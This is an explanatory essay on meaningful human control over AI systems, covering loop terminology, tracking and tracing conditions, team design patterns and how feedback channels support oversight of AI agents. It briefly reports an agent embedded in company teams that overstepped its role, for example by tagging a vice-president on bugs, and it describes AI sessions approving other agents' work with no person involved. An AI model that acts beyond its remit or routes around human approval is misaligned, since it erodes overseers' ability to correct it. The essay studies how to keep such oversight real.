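# Meaningful Human Control in Human-AI Teams: Feedback Channels and Trust Calibration

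## Human-AI teams and the idea of meaningful human control

A system is under meaningful human control when it responds to the relevant human reasons and some informed person can answer for what it does. The phrase comes from arguments about weapons, but people now use it wherever an AI system does part of the work and a person is supposed to be in charge. This arrangement is a human-AI team, in which one or more people and one or more AI systems depend on each other to do a shared task.

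In an emergency department, for example, an AI triage assistant might read each new patient's notes and vital signs and propose how urgently the patient needs care, and a clinician confirms or changes the ranking. In an office, a worker might hand a customer inbox to an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as sending messages or changing files. The agent sorts the mail, drafts replies, sends some and leaves the rest for the worker. Both people are formally in charge, but the clinician may have no way to see why the assistant ranked one patient above another, and the worker may correct an email only after the agent has sent it.

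### In the loop, on the loop, and supervisory control

Engineers and lawyers often describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses something, selects an action and carries it out. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorts robotic weapons this way. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. The labels also apply to other work. The triage assistant has a human in the loop if no ranking takes effect until the clinician confirms it. The email agent has a human on the loop if it sends replies on its own while the worker watches and can stop it.

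An older term, supervisory control, describes the person's job. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, use it for the work of starting, monitoring and adjusting a process that a computer otherwise runs. They had power plants, aircraft and industrial robots in mind, and they took the name from the office: a supervisor gives general directives, staff turn them into detailed actions, and the staff send back a summary. The supervisor's work follows a five-step cycle:

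1. plan what the computer should do;
2. instruct it;
3. monitor it, making small adjustments;
4. intervene if necessary;
5. learn from the experience, so as to plan better next time.

Feedback in this cycle takes very little time within monitoring, longer between an intervention and a new instruction, and longest between learning and the next plan. A lift operator who sees a late passenger and presses the "door open" button is a simple supervisor in this sense.

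Sheridan and Hennessy acknowledged that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex system, and might not be able to weigh it all even with full information. So they wanted the system to supply only the information a given decision needs, in the most understandable form, to draw attention to failures, and to suggest possible actions or at least set out their likely results. These requirements are demanding, and putting a person in front of a screen does nothing to meet them.

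A person can be in the loop without controlling anything. Article 36 (2014), a British organisation that works on the law and policy of weapons, gave diplomats the example of an operator who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information. The operator is in the loop because every shot needs a human command, but contributes nothing that a wire from the light to the gun would not. A clinician who confirms each triage ranking without seeing the patient or the reasons for the ranking is in much the same position, as is a worker who clicks "allow" on every email.

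Human control can be just as weak when the person is on the loop. Human Rights Watch classes a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. Experimental research also supports this concern. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, reviews decades of research on automation and describes "out-of-the-loop" problems, in which people who monitor an automated system lose track of the situation and then perform badly when they have to step in. The committee attributes these problems to lapses of vigilance, misplaced trust, poor feedback from the system, and the lower engagement of people who have little to do, and it expects people to monitor AI systems poorly. Much of the underlying work used simulated tasks and older kinds of automation, so the size of the effect in an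 office with an email agent is uncertain, but the mechanism does not seem specific to cockpits.

Conversely, someone can exercise a good deal of control without approving each action. Article 36 discusses sensor-fused weapons, which search an area for objects that match a programmed profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strike the first match. The commander cannot intervene after launch, but chooses the area and knows roughly how long the search will last. If the area is small and the search short, the commander may be able to judge in advance what else is there. Otherwise, the area might contain a tractor or a school bus that fits the profile. The commander's control depends on what they know and decide before launch, which the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not capture.

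### Where the phrase came from

Article 36 coined "meaningful human control" in a dispute with the British government. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control." But two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without a human authorising the attack. The ministry considered this "entirely legal" if the system could properly assess the principles of the law of war and satisfy the rules of engagement.

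Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April, set the two positions side by side. A human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, the organisation pointed out, so a promise of "human control" with nothing added rules out very little. It therefore asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with at least three requirements:

- Information: the operator and the planners know the context of the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there.
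- Action: a human takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The word "individual" mattered as much as "meaningful". Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful once a system carries out several attacks that each need their own timely consideration. Without that limit, a single approval could cover a whole campaign. The worker with the inbox also faces the question of how much a single approval should cover, though the stakes are far lower. Approving one email, approving a batch of forty and approving "deal with the complaints" give the worker very different amounts of control.

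The phrase soon reached the United Nations talks on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines. The treaty's member states agreed in 2013 to convene experts on autonomous weapons, and meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* reports that delegations from 87 countries attended the 2014 meeting.

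*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reports that many welcomed meaningful human control as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more work on the idea. UNIDIR saw the phrase as appealing because people without technical knowledge could use it and it did not depend on predicting the technology. The central disagreement it identified was whether an operator must monitor the system and make every critical decision, or whether good design and predictable behaviour can provide enough control without a person in the loop for each attack. UNIDIR also cited the analyst Paul Scharre's observation that many existing weapons that nobody objects to would fail one of the minimum standards proposed at the 2014 meeting. A definition strict enough to exclude the systems people fear may therefore also exclude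 familiar ones.

Critics complained that "meaningful" was vague. Article 36 (2016) largely accepted this, but replied that "appropriate" or "effective" would be equally vague until states said what the control consists of. It started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a human who presses a button on a computer's cue, without understanding, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Something more is therefore necessary, and "meaningful" is the term for it that still has to be defined. Article 36 proposed defining it through predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with the possibility of timely intervention, and accountability.

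*Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), found broad agreement among government experts that humans must retain "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control, but less clarity beyond that. A post on the ICRC's blog (ICRC, 2018) raised the more basic doubt that people may be unable to meet the conditions for such control in practice, however carefully those conditions are written, because of human cognitive limits. Talks on autonomous weapons continue.

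Meanwhile the idea spread from weapons to automated driving, medical diagnosis and judicial assistance, as Liu and Xu (2025) describe in *Human-controllable AI*. For medicine, they ask that a physician who disputes an AI's diagnosis be able to change it and that the change take effect. For cars, they want society, rather than a programmer alone, to decide whose safety comes first in a crash. The phrase was already five years old in 2018, when the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, whom Liu and Xu credit with introducing the concept, published a theory of it. Their theory requires tracking (the system responds to the relevant human reasons) and tracing (someone who understood the system can answer for the outcome). AI agents are a more recent case. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the AI company Anthropic proposes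 that developers measure how well they oversee the actions of agents on their own systems.

### The control loop

Leaving aside the particular technology, control during a task runs through a loop of five steps:

1. The AI reports what it has done or found, or asks what to do.
2. A person understands the report or question and decides.
3. An instruction goes back to the AI.
4. The AI changes course.
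5. The AI reports the result, and the person can check it.

A human-AI team needs feedback channels in both directions. A feedback channel is any route that carries information about the work from the AI to the human, such as a progress summary, or instructions and corrections from the human to the AI, such as a stop button.

Suppose the email agent reports that it will offer refunds to forty customers whose parcels came late. The worker knows that twelve of them have already been refunded and tells the agent to leave them out. The agent removes them, sends twenty-eight offers and lists the recipients. The loop works here, but it could have failed at any point. If the agent had reported only that it was "handling complaints", the worker would have had nothing to decide about. If it had sent the offers before reporting, the instruction would have come too late. If it had left the twelve out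 of this batch but included them in the next, only the final report would have revealed the mistake.

The second step depends on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. The worker who recognises the dozen names can do all three, while one who has read every line of the agent's log but does not know about the earlier refunds can do only the first.

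How closely a person checks an AI's work depends partly on trust. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the AI will do the job properly, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output or leaving a task to it. Trust and reliance do not always match. A clinician who distrusts the triage assistant may still follow its rankings on a crowded night because there is no time to do otherwise. Sheridan and Hennessy made the related point that operators' behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, not how trustworthy it is. Operators who trust a sound system too little may spend their time checking low-level functions or take the task back altogether, while those who trust a poor system too much see no reason to check it.

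### Why long tasks make the question practical

An assistant that answers one question at a time keeps the feedback loop going, because it does nothing more until the person replies. Agents can now do much more between replies. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon". The measure rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need for it, and a model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In March 2025 the best horizon on METR's largely software tasks was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

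That number measures the human expert's working time, not how long an agent runs. Because the agent succeeds only half the time, someone also has to check whether each piece of work succeeded, and for a task that takes an expert 27 hours, checking may be a substantial job in itself.

People already leave agents alone for long stretches. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, the developer Juraj Blahunka (2026) describes a night in which coding agents built eleven features of a phone app in 14.6 hours. An AI session acting as manager approved each agent's plan. Two other AI systems reviewed the code, the agent fixed the problems they found, and the manager merged the feature and started the next. AI systems handled the approvals and reviews that a human might have done, so no step required a person.

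This may be sensible for a note-taking app, whose owner can inspect the features in the morning and throw out the bad ones, but it is less obviously so for an agent that sends email, since nobody can recall a message once a customer has read it. Article 36's 2016 paper argues more generally that, in environments of equal complexity, a system that operates independently over a wider area or for longer is less predictable, and so less under human control. People and objects move in and out of the area, and the commander's aims may change. An inbox also changes overnight. A customer may withdraw a complaint, or the worker's manager may change the refund policy at six in the evening. Unless a feedback channel passes these changes on, the agent will keep sending offers under the old policy.

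## What makes control meaningful

An email agent that keeps sending refund offers after the manager has changed the policy is still doing what someone told it to do. Whether anyone still controls it depends on what counts as control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave an influential answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, building on an older philosophical debate about when people are responsible for their actions.

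### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they had "guidance control" over it. The first of its two requirements is that the process by which the person decided must respond to reasons. It must lead them to recognise strong reasons to act or hold back, and to follow those reasons, across a fair range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble in the street and knows they ought to help, but cannot leave the house, does not meet this requirement.

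The process must also be the person's own. They have to see that their decisions affect the world and that others may blame them for those effects, and they need good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of their decision process, so they cannot blame it afterwards. A brainwashed person does not meet this condition, even if they respond to reasons perfectly well, because the reasons are somebody else's.

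Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they think people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes. This makes their theory usable for machines. If responsibility required a special human power to escape causation, handing a decision to a machine might automatically end that responsibility. Guidance control depends only on what the process leading to the action was like, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of that process. They turn responsiveness to reasons into their tracking condition and ownership into their tracing condition, and hold that a system must meet both to be under meaningful human control.

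### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the facts of the situation. "Responds" has a technical sense here, which comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and concerns what would happen if things were different:

- If a relevant fact were different, the system would register the difference.
- If the people's reasons were different, the system would behave differently to match.

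Correct results are therefore not enough for meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that separated photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. They also describe a British naval defence system in the Falklands War. By their account, the commanders wanted to stop enemy missiles, but the system classified missiles by type and treated an incoming Exocet fired by Argentina as friendly because an ally used Exocets.

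Whether a system meets the condition depends partly on where it is used. An automated car that cannot deal safely with cyclists fails it on an ordinary street, but may meet it on a road with separate lanes for automated traffic, where the situations it would mishandle do not arise. Probabilistic systems can also meet the condition, but somebody has to decide how reliable their responses must be for the task.

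A system can also pass this test without being good. If a commander carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon tracks the commander's reasons. The attack is therefore under human control, even though it is a crime.

### Tracing

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

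People can be responsible for an outcome because of something they did or failed to do earlier. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but chose earlier to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system, to which the pilot normally defers in a split-second emergency. The system's behaviour can be traced to a pilot who checked beforehand that it would leave them able to do what they ought to do, and who knows when to override it. If the pilot skipped the check, they are responsible because of that omission. If the pilot checked properly but an engineer or inspector failed to do their part, the engineer or inspector may be responsible.

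The failing case is more instructive because everyone in it is well-meaning. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders know they will answer for it but overestimate what it can do because they lack training. Each group has part of the necessary knowledge, but no single person has all of it, so nobody meets the condition. Something similar could easily happen with the email agent. Its vendor may know that it confuses returned parcels with late ones, while the worker who will have to apologise to the customers does not.

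Tracing therefore requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the bad outcome, not just someone to blame afterwards.

### Four properties, and what they ask of a feedback channel

The two conditions do not specify what an engineer should build. To address this gap, *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that a human-AI system should have. The Delft group behind the paper, which includes van den Hoven, developed the properties through structured brainstorming across several disciplines and illustrated them with an automated car and a video-interview hiring system, so they are design proposals, not experimental findings. Each property affects what must pass between the person and the AI.

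The system needs an explicit domain of morally relevant situations in which it should operate. Car makers already specify an "operational design domain", the roads and conditions in which automated driving is supposed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also ask what the system ought to do there, since a hammer can be used as a weapon but that use is not acceptable. They expect the edges of the moral domain to stay blurred and want people, not the AI, to decide when to depart from it. A feedback channel therefore has to carry the limits to the AI and return a warning to people when a case falls near or outside them. For example, if a customer's complaint about a late parcel also mentions an injury from the product, the email agent should pass it to the worker before replying.

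People and AI also need compatible representations of the task, their roles and each other's limits. When the driver thinks the car is in control and the car's software treats the driver as in control, nobody is steering. In hiring, a model may score "teamwork" using a different definition from the employer's. Because a log of completed actions won't show such mismatches, the AI has to report how it interprets an instruction early enough for the person to correct it, and the correction has to change how the AI handles later cases.

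Responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take the rule from earlier work on human-machine systems, and it amounts to

$$\text{ability} \ge \text{authority} \ge \text{responsibility}.$$

A hiring manager who has the final say but merely signs off the AI's recommendations has authority without the ability to use it, as does a driver whom the car alerts at the last second. The feedback channel must therefore deliver information while there is still time to act on it, and must include a working way to overrule the AI. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes that teams using AI to write software record, before anything goes wrong, what information a person will have when deciding, what tools they can intervene with, and for how long an intervention will still work. Unless these together give the person a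 usable way to intervene, the person does not have control, even if their job title implies it.

Finally, there should be explicit links between the AI's actions and people who are aware of their responsibility. Whoever makes a morally significant decision should know at the time that they answer for it, even though the AI will carry it out. An investigator should also be able to find the human decisions that led to any outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. A channel can make the worker aware of their responsibility by showing them, before they confirm, that "deal with the complaints" will commit the company to forty refunds. The investigator needs a record that connects each refund to the policy or approval behind it, and to the person who gave it.

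### Control as timely, informed choice

A different definition came out of NATO research on military AI. Michael Boardman and a co-author, Butcher, defined control as a person's ability to make "timely, informed choices" that steer an AI system towards the best possible operational outcomes. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, set out the six dimensions that go with it:

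- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action;
- the ability to change the system's behaviour;
- time to decide and to act;
- understanding of the situation;
- understanding of the system;
- the ability to predict what the system will do.

All six come in degrees.

Boardman and Butcher's definition describes what the person can do, while tracking describes how the system behaves in relation to the person's reasons. A worker with plenty of time, full information and a reliable stop button has control under their definition even if the agent misreads every second instruction, because the worker can keep the outcome acceptable by constantly correcting it. Such an agent is still tracking badly. Their definition is easier to check, since one can ask how many seconds a person had and what was on the screen, but it is less explicit about whose reasons count and who answers for the result.

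Boardman and McNeish describe a common sham, "nominal" control, in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy, without giving them the time, understanding or power to affect anything. Article 36's example of an operator who presses a button when a light comes on fits this description.

The definition also allows prior control, which people exercise by setting instructions or limits before the AI acts. Boardman and McNeish think this may be the only feasible kind when an enemy or the weather cuts communications, when the system must react faster than a person can, or when there are more systems than people to watch them.

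### Is the idea too vague to test?

The old complaint that "meaningful" is vague persists. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even supporters of the requirement have not settled its content. Boardman and McNeish cite the concern, shared by several states, that the requirement's ambiguity makes it a poor tool for policy or law.

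The tracking and tracing conditions make "meaningful human control" less vague, but someone still has to specify which reasons are "relevant" and what counts as "proper" understanding. The term also leaves open which human should have control. A designer controls the training data, an operator accepts or rejects outputs, and a government decides where people may use the system.

Article 36 accepts that the term "meaningful human control" is open and leaves its definition to negotiation, as do Roff and Moyes in *Meaningful Human Control*. This is reasonable for diplomats, but it gives engineers nothing to test.

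*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) describes a breakdown of a driver's reasons into moral ones (obeying the rules), strategic ones (going home), tactical ones (overtaking) and operational ones (steering). If the driver wants a smooth lane change, the test is whether the driver considers the car's lane change smooth. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that researchers applied tracking and tracing in interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features. It adapts the method to software agents, for example by asking users when they believe human approval is necessary. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires with measures of how drivers behave.

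The conditions are therefore testable, at least for a narrow task once someone has specified which reasons are relevant. The studies do not establish which reasons those should be. Tests also need behavioural measures, because a driver's feeling of control is only indirect evidence of control.

### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that the reasons a system tracks must be human. A system can be under control without always following its operator, if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of designers, legislators or others along the chain. A self-driving car, for instance, should obey traffic law but perhaps not one driver's peculiar interpretation of it. This is sensible, but it leaves open whose reasons the email agent should track when the worker wants an empty inbox, the manager wants the refund policy applied, and the customer wants the money.

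"Reason" is also ambiguous. A motivating reason is what a person thinks counts in favour of an action, while a normative reason is what actually does. Suppose the worker tells the agent to skip twelve customers because the worker mistakenly believes they have already had refunds. The agent would skip them if it tracked motivating reasons, but not if it tracked normative ones.

The theory's origins support using normative reasons. An addict acts on a powerful motive, and we doubt the addict's control because the good reasons for stopping have no effect. But good reasons may not belong to anyone in particular. For a utilitarian, the benefit of a refund is as much a reason for the manager or the vendor as for the worker, so we cannot tell who is in control from the fact that the agent tracks it. The most plausible solution is to use the tracking condition to determine whether the system responds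 to the right reasons, and the tracing condition alone to determine who is answerable for it. In practice, when an agent's payment records contradict the worker's instruction, the agent should report the contradiction, because the worker could not find the mistake if the agent silently followed the instruction or silently corrected it.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) address this question for AI agents, using Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons concern a single action, such as braking now or sending this draft, while distal reasons are the plans and values behind it. A self-driving car can respond correctly to every reason to slow, merge or yield and still fail to track the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Human subordinates learn distal reasons through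 training and conversation, but nobody can count on an AI agent to do so. Baum and colleagues therefore want the person delegating the work to write these reasons down beforehand, as rules, constraints, values and conditions for handing a matter back.

This answers the question for the delegator's reasons but is a less complete answer for the customer, whose interests affect the agent only if the delegator, the designer or the law has provided for them.

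### What if nobody can intervene?

A system might track every relevant reason and still be impossible to stop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept in principle that such a system could be under meaningful human control. They thought the robotic weapons of their time would not meet the conditions for control, but that future, highly autonomous ones might, given technical and institutional advances and restricted use. To many people, this will sound more like good luck than control. Part of the reply is that tracking is never enough by itself, because tracing also requires someone who understood the system before releasing it. The Delft group's third property goes further and requires a reasonable way to overrule the AI.

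The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, raises the opposite objection, that even tracking is too strict a requirement. He imagines a smart thermostat that keeps his office comfortable for him. On a day when he wears a thick sweater, it lowers the temperature, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition falls ill. The thermostat did not take this moral reason into account, yet Wood thinks he controlled it throughout and forgot about his colleague. He would say the same even if he could change the setting only early in the morning.

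He argues that commanders establish control over a weapon system by limiting where, when and against what it operates. If an anti-tank weapon cannot tell tanks from bulldozers, commanders can keep it away from farmland or use it only at night. In his view, humans have control if they set these rules, even if none of them takes part in the firing.

The thermostat is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply tracking to the whole system of person, machine and interface, so the thermostat need not recognise moral reasons by itself. If Wood had remembered his colleague in the morning, he would have chosen a different setting and the room would have been warmer. But if the colleague telephones at noon to announce the visit, Wood has a new reason and no way to act on it, so the room stays cold. Under the tracking condition, he no longer has control with respect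 to that reason. This verdict is more useful for an agent that works through the night, because it shows where a channel is missing.

The theory also suggests that prior control is enough when a task is short and confined, because the relevant reasons are unlikely to change before it ends. As tasks get longer and their settings more changeable, the responsiveness that the theory requires depends more on having some way to reach the system while it operates.

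### "In control at all times"

A promise that a human is always in control can mean that a person constantly operates the system, that a person can always intervene, or that the system always stays responsive to human reasons. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control exercised in advance from control exercised in real time. Only the promise of responsiveness can rely on both. The differences become clear when a connection fails, for example when an uncrewed cargo vessel loses its link to shore mid-voyage.

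Meaningful human control does not have to mean constant operation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a controller need not be close to the action in space or time. If control did require constant operation, it would end whenever the communication link dropped. The requirement would also defeat the purpose of delegation. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour, and having to approve each one would return the work to her. Nor does constant involvement guarantee control, since a person who makes every decision by deferring to a machine's recommendation has, in Wood's term, "offloaded" their will.

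Requiring that people be able to intervene is more reasonable, and a stop button on shore meets that requirement while the link works. But if control means only the ability to intervene, it ends when the link fails, regardless of what the vessel does next. A vessel that holds a safe position would count as no more controlled than one that continues through a newly closed shipping lane, even though that difference matters most to the people responsible for them.

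A system can stay responsive to human reasons even when nobody can reach it. The University of York describes "minimal risk states", fallback conditions that designers choose in advance. A car might slow down and pull to the side of the road. A vessel might continue for several days to reach port, or stay where it is until a rescue mission arrives. Which is better depends on the cargo, the traffic and the weather. If someone has weighed these beforehand and the vessel can detect the relevant conditions, its conduct still reflects their reasons.

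The theory requires responsiveness to reasons and a person who understood that the link might fail and is responsible for the fallback. The ability to intervene is a means to that responsiveness, though often an indispensable one, because planners cannot anticipate every reason that may arise. If the shipping lane closes during the outage and the vessel cannot detect this, it fails to track that reason, however careful the planning was.

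The email agent can also lose its connection. If it then keeps applying a refund policy that the manager has dropped, it is no longer tracking the manager's reasons. If the worker has set it to save its replies as drafts whenever it cannot check for new instructions, it will not send anything the worker might want to take back. Pausing is not always safe, though. If an emergency department's triage assistant simply stopped, it would leave a queue of unranked patients, so its fallback should be to alert the staff and hand the ranking over to them.

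## How control is divided between the human and the AI

When a triage assistant fails and hands the ranking back to the staff, people have to decide on the spot what someone had settled in advance. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five ways of dividing control, each called a team design pattern. A team design pattern is a reusable description of how a team divides tasks, monitoring and authority between humans and AI. The five patterns differ mainly in when people exercise control and what they must know to do it. The examples are military, but most of the problems also arise with an email agent.

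### Real-time control, alone or shared

Under real-time control, each command specifies an action, the robot carries it out immediately and exactly, and the operator sees the result in time to give the next command. The operator needs situation awareness, which includes knowing where the robot is and what it is doing. Van Diggelen and colleagues extend this to ethics, so the operator should also know whom each possible action would affect and how those people would regard it. For example, a soldier flying a small reconnaissance drone can weigh the mission against the privacy of the civilians on the screen and turn the drone away.

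The pattern also covers a supervisor who mostly watches and steps in when necessary. It fails when the communication link drops, when events move faster than a person can react, or when one person has too much to follow.

In distributed real-time control, several people share that load. A pilot and a sensor operator fly the Reaper, a large armed drone, from a ground station, while a mission coordinator oversees the mission and an intelligence analyst helps interpret the images. None of them needs all the information as long as the group has it between them. The crew still sends the aircraft direct commands and receives video from it, but they also need good channels among themselves so that, for example, the pilot finds out if the analyst notices a civilian near the target. Sharing control also makes it harder to say who is responsible for the outcome.

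### Prior control and the funeral procession

People use prior control when they cannot steer the robot in real time, because the link is down or the mission requires radio silence. The robot carries out a plan made hours or days earlier, and the person gets no feedback during the task.

The person therefore needs anticipatory awareness, the ability to imagine what situations the robot may meet, how it will behave in them, and what moral questions they will raise. This has to cover events that have given no sign yet, whereas the anticipation involved in situation awareness extends what is already happening, as when an operator judges where a moving vehicle will be in ten seconds.

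Van Diggelen and colleagues imagine someone at a base who sends a drone to photograph a village from low altitude. The village has sacred buildings, so the person plans a route around them. The drone needs no moral judgement because a human has already made the moral decision. But a funeral procession comes along the route, and the drone follows its instructions and flies low over the mourners. The person presumably avoided the buildings out of respect for religious life, but the instructions covered only the buildings, and the person will not learn of the procession until it is too late.

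On van Diggelen and colleagues' account, the person had meaningful control if their picture of the village matched what the drone met. This makes control partly a matter of luck, since the same instructions would have amounted to control on a day without a funeral. The tracking condition is stricter because it depends on what the drone would have done if there had been a procession, which is the same on both days. By this standard, the person never had control with respect to the reason a procession would have given, even if nothing went wrong.

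A simple model shows how much a short task and a stable setting help. Suppose that surprises serious enough to change the instructions arrive independently, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that the plan is still sound after $t$ hours is then

$$P(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

If one such surprise occurs every twenty hours on average, a plan has about a 90% chance of lasting two hours but only a 50% chance of lasting fourteen. In a busier place, with one every two hours, the chance of lasting two hours falls to 37%. These figures are only illustrative because real surprises come in clusters, but they show why a time limit helps and why it is not enough to make a plan reliable in a chaotic setting.

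The Harpy, a weapon that searches for enemy radars and destroys them, has such a limit. The operator specifies a radar signature, and the weapon circles for up to two hours, looking for a match to attack. The operator has to foresee conditions only for those two hours, and the Harpy's designers did not intend it for highly unpredictable places such as cities. Standing permission rules for an email agent are also a form of prior control and can go out of date.

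Van Diggelen (2023) suggests in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that a machine could detect that a situation is morally sensitive and leave the decision to a human. For example, a drone that recognised a crowd could turn back or, if it had a communications link, ask a human what to do. This is only a partial remedy, because the drone would have to recognise the crowd, so somebody must still have anticipated that crowds might matter.

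### Goal-based control

In unpredictable places, a person cannot write out the right actions beforehand, and elsewhere doing so may take too long. Under goal-based control, the person gives the machine a goal and the machine chooses the actions. The person still needs anticipatory awareness, as well as what van Diggelen and colleagues call system understanding, which means knowing how the machine will turn the goal into actions in different circumstances. This does not require expertise in neural networks. A driver who enters a destination in a navigation system needs to know only that there are roads to it and that the system will obey basic traffic rules.

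Like prior control, this pattern does not require any feedback until the task is over. It fails when the person cannot predict what the machine will do to achieve the goal. *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film made to warn about autonomous weapons, shows tiny drones that receive a photograph of a face and kill the person it matches. An operator would need to know whether the drone attacks a target surrounded by bystanders, what it does with people who look alike, and how it handles a half-hidden face. Van Diggelen and colleagues doubt that any operator could know all this. The operator also cannot rely on the manufacturer's judgement, because the manufacturer is far from the scene and does not know the circumstances.

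The line between an action and a goal is blurred. "Send these twenty-eight refund offers" is close to an action, while "deal with the complaints" leaves the email agent much freedom. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) notes that theories of operational control often assume that a system's way of deciding is fairly bounded and does not change. With an AI agent, a worker's understanding of the system can become outdated overnight if the vendor updates the model.

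### Human-machine teaming

The fifth pattern is meant for complex situations where neither constant control nor full instructions are feasible. People and machines work on a joint activity, communicate when they need to coordinate, and otherwise work apart. In van Diggelen and colleagues' example, two soldiers and two dog-shaped robots search a house, with the robots going ahead into the dangerous spaces. One robot finds a hidden compartment and alerts the soldiers, who secure the area. The other detects a man hiding in a closet and guides the soldiers to arrest him.

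In this pattern, the human needs justified trust that the robots will do the right things, pursue the right goals and coordinate when necessary. Instructions can change the goals, the actions or the division of work as the task proceeds. Feedback comes from the shared work itself, and over time it shows the human how much trust the robots deserve. The human has less to do than under real-time control but must stay ready to act. The pattern fails if a robot does not recognise when it should consult someone, because the human may be relying on it to do so.

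Van Diggelen and colleagues concluded that machines could not yet work in teams well enough for this kind of control. Agents have become far more capable since, but being good at tasks doesn't necessarily make them good at teamwork. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Google researchers of an AI agent embedded in more than 20 of the company's teams. The agent could find obscure software bugs, but it also treated old documents as current, turned casual brainstorming into documents nobody wanted, and tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs.

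The five patterns combine three choices: what is controlled (actions, goals or a joint activity), when, and by whom. Each choice has three options, which gives 27 combinations, so other patterns are possible. In lane assistance, for example, the driver and the car steer at the same time, while a ship's supervisor may change the vessel's goals in real time by setting waypoints.

### How much can the human's input change?

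The patterns describe what a person must know, but not how much the person's answers can affect the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to classify human-AI arrangements by this influence. It models the AI as an "oracle machine" $T$, a deterministic procedure that can pause to ask an outside source, the oracle, a question. The human is the oracle, represented by a function $f$ that maps questions to answers, and $T^f$ is the whole system.

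A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can send the computation down different paths and lead to more than one possible output. An emergency stop, which ends the run with no output, does not count. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three arrangements and illustrate them with a route planner:

- Trivial monitoring has no real queries. The planner proposes one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it.
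- Endpoint action has exactly one real query, and the human's answer is the output. The planner offers the fastest route, the most fuel-efficient one and so on, and the driver chooses.
- Involved interaction has more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver writes "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner asks when, with whom and with what luggage. It may end up suggesting a train, or a day closer to the sibling's birthday.

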